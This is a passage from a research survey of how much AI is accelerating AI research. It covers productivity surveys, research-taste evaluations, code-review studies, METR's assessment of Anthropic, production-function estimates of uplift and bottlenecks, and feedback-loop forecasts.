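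Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's broader survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

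Even if Kwa is right, overall progress would speed up by less than the uplift he estimates. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had increased its own pace of progress by much less than a factor of two. Kwa finds this compatible with his estimate. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times computing to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

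### Who picks the better next step?

Kwa's calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. Much of the other work depends on research taste. If AI could supply that taste, one of the slowest parts of the research cycle would speed up too.

Anthropic tested one part of this skill on sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on course. Several Claude models read the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

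A model could win most of these comparisons and still have worse judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and researchers may choose well the rest of the time. The best model in November 2025 won little more than half of the comparisons, even though the researchers' choices were known to be poor. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the models have probably improved, but it is hard to tell by how much. The judge is itself a Claude model, so it may also favor the kind of step it would have taken.

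### An AI researcher with someone else's hands

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with people more directly, using eight tasks that resemble work at a leading AI company, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests. To separate taste from coding skill, the study splits the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run the code. A second agent, the Coder, does that and is always Opus 4.8. Each Researcher gets one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

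Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts used the same Coder under the same limits, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline for the models.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the expert's chip time divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same score. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that average, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

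Good taste therefore saves computing as well as people's time. It can also shorten waits that extra chips would not. Experiments in TasteVal run one after another, so a Researcher who learns more from each one needs fewer rounds. The measured gain is still far below the hundredfold improvement Greenblatt guessed a vastly superhuman researcher could bring.

The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the models' final scores, regardless of how long they took, doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching an expert's result, while their lead in the final result has grown more slowly. This could happen if most tasks yield quick gains at first and small ones later, because a model can then save many hours without ending up much further ahead.

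Extra thinking may also replace some computing. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early, as Davidson had imagined fast AI researchers might. Its multiplier rose by 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, but the confidence interval for the gain in the multiplier includes zero.

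A researcher who could perfectly predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and compared their predictions with a simple rule that each score would equal the previous one. The best models closed about half the gap between that rule and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90 percent of the gap until 2030, so for some years they will still have to run many experiments to learn the results.

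### What TasteVal leaves out

The tasks are deliberately easy to score. A model can usually find out within ten minutes how well its latest attempt did, while a company developing a new model often has to decide for itself what counts as progress. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks. The experts might also have done worse without a score, but they were never tested that way.

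Models were also less careful than the best experts about telling real improvements from chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. If a team relies on such a model, a person may have to do this checking, and the time saved on designing experiments could instead be spent deciding which results to believe.

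Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new idea in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most combined or adjusted published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72 percent of their submissions combined existing methods, 20 percent used a standard recipe, and 8 percent changed one. Anthropic believes most progress in AI research comes from this kind of work. If so, a lack of originality need not hold the research back much. But if progress depends on a few large ideas, we can learn little from TasteVal about how soon AI will produce them.

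It also gives every Researcher a problem to solve, although picking the problem may be the most valuable part of research taste. Models do worse at picking problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 percent.

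That gap is uncertain, because the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The human standard of 77 percent also applies only to pairs where the researchers were confident after discussion and gave clearly different scores. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. So on most pairs, a company might not lose much by letting an AI choose. No one carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

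Other tests had similar results. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgment therefore still seems to be in short supply, but at a different stage of the work. People at AI companies can increasingly leave the design of an experiment to a model, but they still have to choose the problem and say what a good answer would look like.

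### The same task with two models

These tests compare AI with people, but most researchers now work with AI. It has become difficult to measure how much AI helps them by having some people work without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that many developers would no longer take part in METR's trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused may have been the people AI helped most, so the results probably understated its benefit.

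METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new examples). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a 1.8x speedup.

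Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey or a count of lines of code. The result shows that a newer model can save people a good deal of time even when they already have a capable one. If their judgment had been a strict bottleneck on this task, the better model should have made little difference.

But the task suited AI unusually well. The goal was fixed, and anyone could check an improvement by timing the program. Anthropic gives its own models a similar task with no human help. Their average speedup rose from about 3 times with Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. METR's pilot also counted only active human work, so the result doesn't show how much sooner a project would finish if it had to wait for chips or for a manager's approval.

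### Twice the code for each reviewer

Once an idea has become code, another person usually reviews that code before it joins the shared codebase. This review takes human attention and is hard to speed up, and AI increases the amount of code to review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. They came close only in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute part of the increase to AI. They compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI increased the number of pull requests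 by a factor of 1.46.

The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, which left each with about twice as many pull requests. But the work didn't pile up, because the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

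Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without commenting. People's capacity for careful review therefore barely grew, much as Baumol would have expected of work that consists of a person's attention. The company reached its goal because reviewers gave each change less attention.

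It is hard to tell whether this did any harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after merging them, which is good evidence against a rush of obvious failures. But a team undoes a change only when someone notices a problem and decides that removing the change is the best remedy, so this measure misses code that works today but will be hard to build on next year. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the total, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. After AI-written changes, developers did not make fixes any more often than they added new features.

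AI review does not seem to remove the burden of human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of code review, found no sign that using AI had ended developers' difficulty in handling more reviews. It reports that 79 percent of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but 89 percent also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is a new task. The study could not establish cause and effect, and its interviews suggest that people turned to AI review because they already had too much to read.

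Human reviewers still catch things that automatic tests miss. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. That was in March 2026, and models have improved since. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the estimate measures what AI adds to human review, but not how many faults the engineers catch that Claude would miss.

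### Between writing code and releasing it

A merged change still has to become part of something that people use. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang followed this process further than He and colleagues did. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

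As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times as often, coding would have taken about 36 percent of the time needed for a release before the speedup. Even instant coding would then make releases only 56 percent more frequent, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. That work might include testing, agreeing on what to build, and making separate changes fit together.

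The calculation treats all releases as the same size and all the new activity as useful. If developers put more into each release, the delay after coding is smaller than it looks. If much of the new code had little value, as Kwa fears is happening at Anthropic, developers may be short of good ideas rather than people to test and approve them. The weak growth in downloads fits the second explanation, though it could also be because users have limited time to try new software.

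The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues counted changes that developers merged, and a company can double that count by easing its reviews. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted finished releases, which also depend on every step after merging. A company that clears its code review queue may therefore move the delay to a later step.

### How far AI research resembles other software

AI companies may gain more from coding tools than the firm that He and colleagues studied. At that firm, AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in codebases created since 2022, but only about 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The firm's oldest code dates from 2012, while Anthropic has been writing code only since 2021.

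Research code can also be put to use sooner than commercial code. A program that runs one experiment has no customers and may never run again, so its author can often skip the steps that slow a commercial release. The experiment's conclusion still has to be right, though, and a fault in the program may make a poor idea look good without causing a crash that someone would notice. Researchers therefore save time on reviewing code but need more time for checking results, a task on which TasteVal found the models less careful than the best experts.

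The code behind a large training run is closer to ordinary commercial software. Thousands of chips run it for months, and a mistake can waste much of that time. A company therefore has good reason to keep careful human review for changes to this code, even if it relaxes review elsewhere. Because these reviews are on the critical path, a few slow ones could delay a new model more than a long queue of minor changes would.

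*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how 224 organizations that work on AI review their public code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave contributors equal weight, which suggests that it came from a few very active people. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

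So the heaviest users of AI in this field seem to have responded as the software company did, by having people read a smaller share of the code. But the study could trace AI in only 17 percent of changes by the end of the period, and some of the code it counted as human was probably written with AI. Leading companies keep most of their research code private and may review it differently.

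## How fast is AI research going now, and what limits it?

Leading AI companies keep most of their research private, so outsiders usually have to judge its pace from released models and any figures the companies publish. METR got a closer look at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that other outsiders have not seen, though Anthropic removed much of that evidence from the public version.

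### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the AI news site Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

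METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how one analyzes the scores. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for why this is lower than 1.9. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make progress since then look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be right.

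Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this from the public models alone. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. A lasting rise in the rate is better evidence than a single jump that the research itself is going faster, because a jump could come from a backlog of improvements that reached one model all at once, as may have happened with OpenAI's Spud.

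METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because AI helps most with work that is easy to score. If Anthropic's models improved more slowly at vaguer work, such as picking a research problem, the index might not show it.

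METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

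### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can therefore see the trend in the index but little of the evidence and analysis behind it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration and METR's reasons for crediting most of it to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

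METR concluded that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take this on trust, because they can't tell whether METR thought that Anthropic had plenty of chips, that small experiments were good enough, or that AI would soon take over more of the reviewing. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

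Bottlenecks also limit Anthropic's research today. Its staff informally say that internal models give them about a 12-fold uplift, according to Cotra, but progress has only about doubled. If both figures are right, most of the researchers' gain is not reaching the finished models.

Two very different accounts fit these figures. Under Amdahl's law, the work that became 12 times faster would have made up about 55 percent of the original time, and the pace could never exceed 2.2 times the old one, so Anthropic would already be close to its limit. In a Cobb-Douglas function where researchers' work has a weight of 0.28, a 12-fold uplift also doubles the pace of progress, but there is no ceiling, and a 100-fold uplift would make progress 3.6 times as fast. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks might have helped readers choose between the two accounts.

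### Cotra's route from two to ten

Staff surveys are a weak basis for estimating uplift, so Cotra infers from the doubling of progress how much faster the researchers must have become. Each step of this inference requires a further assumption.

She begins by assuming that AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms but not the growth of training compute. Since both contribute to capabilities, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If they used to provide a share *a* of all progress, the required speedup is

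(2 − (1 − *a*)) / *a* = 1 + 1/*a*

This is 2.5 if algorithms provided two-thirds of progress and 3 if they provided half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, she assumes that researchers' labor and experiment compute matter about equally, that they combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that AI increases only the labor. The speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labor, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

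Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, and a company needs more and more labor to keep the new pace. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months.

The size of this last step depends on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Suppose research effort (labor and compute combined) previously had to double every year to keep progress steady. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, effort must grow by a factor of 2^2.5, or 5.7, in a year. That is 2.8 times the old growth, and if all the extra comes from labor, labor must grow eightfold on top of its normal growth. Three months at this pace would raise the required uplift from 6.25 to about 10.5, and a full year would raise it to 50. METR's view that other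 factors mattered more than AI in late 2025 therefore helps keep Cotra's estimate plausible.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain and says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. She compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

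If her second step is right, it also rules out some of the stricter bottlenecks. With equal weights and a ρ of −1, the value Benjamin Jones used for science in general, no amount of extra labor could more than double the speed of progress in algorithms, so a speedup of 2.5 would also require experiment compute to have grown faster than before.

### Greenblatt's rule

The rule that Thomas Kwa borrowed for his study of Anthropic's code leads to a lower figure. Ryan Greenblatt had proposed it in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

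speed of software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor means how many times faster everyone at the company works, and compute means how many times more experiment compute they have. The exponents add up to 1, so if both inputs doubled, research would go twice as fast. If only labor increased, everyone would have to work 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times faster to double the speed of research.

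Most of the gap between 3.5 and Cotra's 10 comes from asking a different question. An uplift of 3.5 doubles *software* progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of all AI progress to growing training compute, so doubling *overall* progress requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. The next table moves from one figure to the other by changing one thing at a time.

| What the uplift has to achieve | Uplift needed |
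|---|---|
| Double software progress (labor exponent 0.55) | 3.5 |
| Double overall progress, when software provides two-thirds of it | 5.3 |
| The same, with a labor exponent of 0.5 | 6.3 |
| The same, after several months in which ideas got harder to find | about 10 |

The two forecasters disagree only slightly about the exponent. The number in the last row is larger because Cotra estimates the uplift today, after months of faster progress, while Greenblatt's rule describes the speed at a single moment and deliberately leaves out diminishing returns.

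The exponents are a bigger source of doubt. Greenblatt considers a labor exponent as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible. By his method, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 with an exponent of 0.3.

Greenblatt's estimate of the uplift in April was much lower than any of these. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's employees work about 1.55 times faster. Under his rule, this makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected for the year.

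METR's central estimate is well above that range. If it is right, an informed forecaster who takes the possibility of very fast progress seriously still underestimated the speedup. But the analysis that includes other companies' models gives a lower figure of 1.4. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, it made progress 1.32 times as fast, which is close to the forecaster's range.

Anthropic's estimate of how much productivity gains speed up AI progress was far more conservative than Greenblatt's. In April, its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt was very skeptical that a 40-fold gain would only double the pace. Under his rule, it would make progress more than five times as fast.

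The company may have meant something else by "productivity". Greenblatt distinguishes a company whose employees do everything four times faster from one that would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI. The second is easier to achieve, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A survey that doesn't separate the two can produce a large number that is a poor measure of research speed. The same doubt applies to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported later in the year.

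### Faster researchers with more chips

Cotra's second step assumes that AI increases labor while experiment compute keeps growing as it did before. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks a company would not behave this way. If AI helps researchers come up with ideas and code them faster, more good ideas are waiting to be tested, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. Anthropic would therefore have a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift.

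Greenblatt's rule shows what this does to AI's share of the credit. Suppose AI multiplies labor by *u* and the company multiplies its experiment compute by *u* as well:

speed of software progress = *u*^0.55 × *u*^0.45 = *u*

On a logarithmic scale, labor provides 55 percent of this acceleration and chips provide 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent covers both, AI's work directly provides 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 percent. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half, and says this doesn't depend on the particular equation.

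The necessary uplift falls too. If researchers had 2.5 times as many chips for experiments as they would otherwise have had, they would need to work only 2.5 times faster, instead of 5.3 or 6.3 times, to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. Accounting for ideas becoming harder to find would raise the figure again, but explaining METR's finding would no longer require a tenfold uplift.

Much of this depends on the price of chips. It makes sense for a company to expand its experiment compute exactly in proportion to the uplift if it can keep buying chips at the same price and each further bit of progress is worth as much to it as the last. If chips get more expensive as it buys more, or suppliers run out, it will buy fewer, and AI's direct share will move from 44 percent back toward 80.

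Anthropic has probably had the money to expand its computing. Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and points out that more revenue pays for more computing. But this doesn't show that Anthropic bought more chips, and the new data centers it would need take years to build. METR found that growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration. That leaves open whether compute for experiments grew, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs larger. A monthly record of the computing used by Anthropic's experiments would test Tadepalli's argument directly.

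People could also disagree about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly say that AI caused the whole 80 percent. The lower figure is the better guide to whether progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, since the extra chips would not be there. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to favor regulations that restrict research compute.

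### No significant speedup at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research a month before METR published. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. The technology news site Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google DeepMind attributed its new model Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organizational investment.

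Decrypt also reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how often people take part, but not how long they take. If an engineer spends thirty seconds correcting an agent that then works for three hours, the change counts toward the 88 percent even though the human hardly delayed it. The change would also count if the agent waited until the next morning for that correction, in which case the human would be the bottleneck.

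By the end of November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, not AI that rebuilds itself without human help. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) attributes the interview to the *Financial Times* and adds that Kavukcuoglu also credited this approach with improving the lab's standing among its competitors.

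The two statements can both be true, because AI can be a major factor in a company's gains without making those gains come faster than before. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need AI's help just to keep its old pace, and its capability index would then rise steadily even as its researchers relied more on AI. Google DeepMind may also have sped up between October and late November, although a change in the trend is hard to detect in so short a time. The statements also had different purposes. A safety report is meant to establish whether research has reached a level that calls for further precautions, while an executive competing for customers and staff has reason to present the lab as a leader. Neither statement includes a number comparable to METR's 1.9.

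It is also possible that Anthropic really did accelerate and some of the other companies did not, which would be consistent with METR's finding of 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

People may still be necessary because AI agents struggle to discover new techniques by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which agents had to find a new training technique without human help. Their results were compared with those of a human-developed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that the agents' models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best efforts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement.

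These results cover a single technique, and Owen and Bye present them as preliminary. But the results do agree with TasteVal, where no model produced a truly new idea. An agent that achieves only 15 percent of such a gain on its own can still save researchers a great deal of time, because they can give it the parts of the project it does well. So the result is compatible with a large uplift at Anthropic, but it suggests that people there still supply something the models lack.

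### Naam's weak feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI helps improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to better research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does so well, and that large gains on those benchmarks bring sharply diminishing practical returns. Companies have also needed exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. Better AI may therefore mainly offset the growing difficulty of the work, which is also one way to interpret the results from Google DeepMind.

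Progress speeds up by itself only if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 today. That is much more pessimistic than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which implied effective returns of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 even after allowing for limited experiment compute. Naam may be measuring the strength of the loop somewhat differently, but on either estimate progress would fade unless people kept adding chips or staff.

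As part of his case, Naam wrote in late September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, though he said that he might be wrong and that better data was needed. But six weeks later METR, relying partly on unreleased models that Naam could not have seen, reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

His main claim still holds, because AI can double the pace of research once without setting off a process that keeps doubling it. Suppose better AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but the models they then build add only slightly to that. Progress would settle at a faster pace, or gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was going in October 2026. To judge whether the process sustains itself, we would need to know whether each new model speeds up work on the next one as much as the model before it did, and one year of faster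 progress is too short to show this.

### Anthropic's threshold

The speed of research also has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that, under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

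The threshold applies to overall progress, so it already accounts for bottlenecks. If AI made coding a hundred times faster but researchers then had to wait months for chips to test each idea, Anthropic would not have reached the threshold. A company can therefore apply the rule without knowing where its bottlenecks are.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative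 than "less than two".

The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that waited for proof that it had passed the threshold could be well beyond it by then. The policy partly allows for this by requiring only an *expected* doubling. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

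The second condition could become the harder one to apply. If Tadepalli is right, only 44 percent of the acceleration comes directly from AI's work, which alone would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast. Someone could therefore argue that Anthropic is still well short of the threshold. But the extra chips would have come in response to AI's help, and a model that doubles the pace of progress leaves just as little time to prepare for its successors even if it does so partly by making chips more valuable.

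### Measuring the bottleneck

Most of these disagreements arise because Cotra and Tadepalli infer what must have happened inside the company from a score on an index, and each inference depends on an assumed production function. Companies could instead record what limits their work while they do it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and human oversight of it. They think a company could collect several of these fairly easily, including its number of researchers, how it divides its computing among different uses, and the share of its research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. They expect records of how researchers spend their time to take somewhat more effort. They also warn that no single metric is enough, since each can change for reasons unrelated to automation.

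Some of these records bear directly on the arguments above.

| Measurement | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Computing used for experiments, for training and for running AI agents | Whether Anthropic bought more experiment compute as its researchers sped up, as Tadepalli expects |
| How researchers divide their time | How easily code substitutes for other work |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing | Whether costs are moving toward chips, as the Baumol effect predicts if chips are the slow input |
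| Time each project spends waiting for chips, for a run to finish or for a person | Which stage is on the critical path |

The second row would be especially informative because, in Kwa's calculation, the share of time researchers now spend coding could be anything from 3.5 to 83 percent, depending on the elasticity of substitution. A simple survey of how researchers spend their time could rule out most of that range.

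Chan and colleagues don't list the last row among the easy places to start, but research companies already log when jobs enter a queue, start and finish. Adding the time of each approval would give a record like the table of the eighteen-day cycle, with real numbers. It would also show when the bottleneck moves from one step to another. Totals for a whole company can hide this, because a long queue for chips doesn't delay a project that is waiting even longer for a decision.

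An experiment could measure the value of each input more directly. A company might randomly choose some teams to get 10 percent more experiment compute for a few months, and others to get enough extra help to work 10 percent faster. Under Greenblatt's rule, the first group should make about 4.4 percent more progress and the second about 5.4 percent. If the teams needed chips and labor in fixed proportions and were short of chips, the first group would gain 10 percent and the second nothing. These differences are small, so the company would need many teams or larger changes to detect them. With small changes, it would also learn only how much each input matters at present. To find out whether there is a ceiling, it would have to give a few teams far more of one input than usual.

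Tests of AI models are becoming less useful for judging how fast AI research is going. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Even a perfect test would not show how much a model's ability contributes to the finished product when the model has to share chips and wait for people.

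Companies may be reluctant to publish such records for the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions, which is that a competitor could learn a lot from how a leading company divides its computing. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might collect them as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies, but they would hide the difference between a company that had doubled its pace and one that had not sped up at all.

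## How do bottlenecks change forecasts?

Records like these would show which stage limits a company's research today. A forecaster also has to estimate how the pace will change as AI takes over more of the work. Most forecasts simulate the same feedback loop, in which better AI software supplies more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further, while new ideas get harder to find.

### A loop that speeds up or fades

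Which of these forces is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total effort ever put into it doubles. Here, software "doubles" when an improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of software takes six months. The company then has twice as many AI researchers as before. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, so it takes only 4.2 months. If *r* is 1, it needs twice as much work and takes six months again. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much work and takes a year. In general,

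time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table follows this run until software is a million times better. The last column adds a ceiling on speed.

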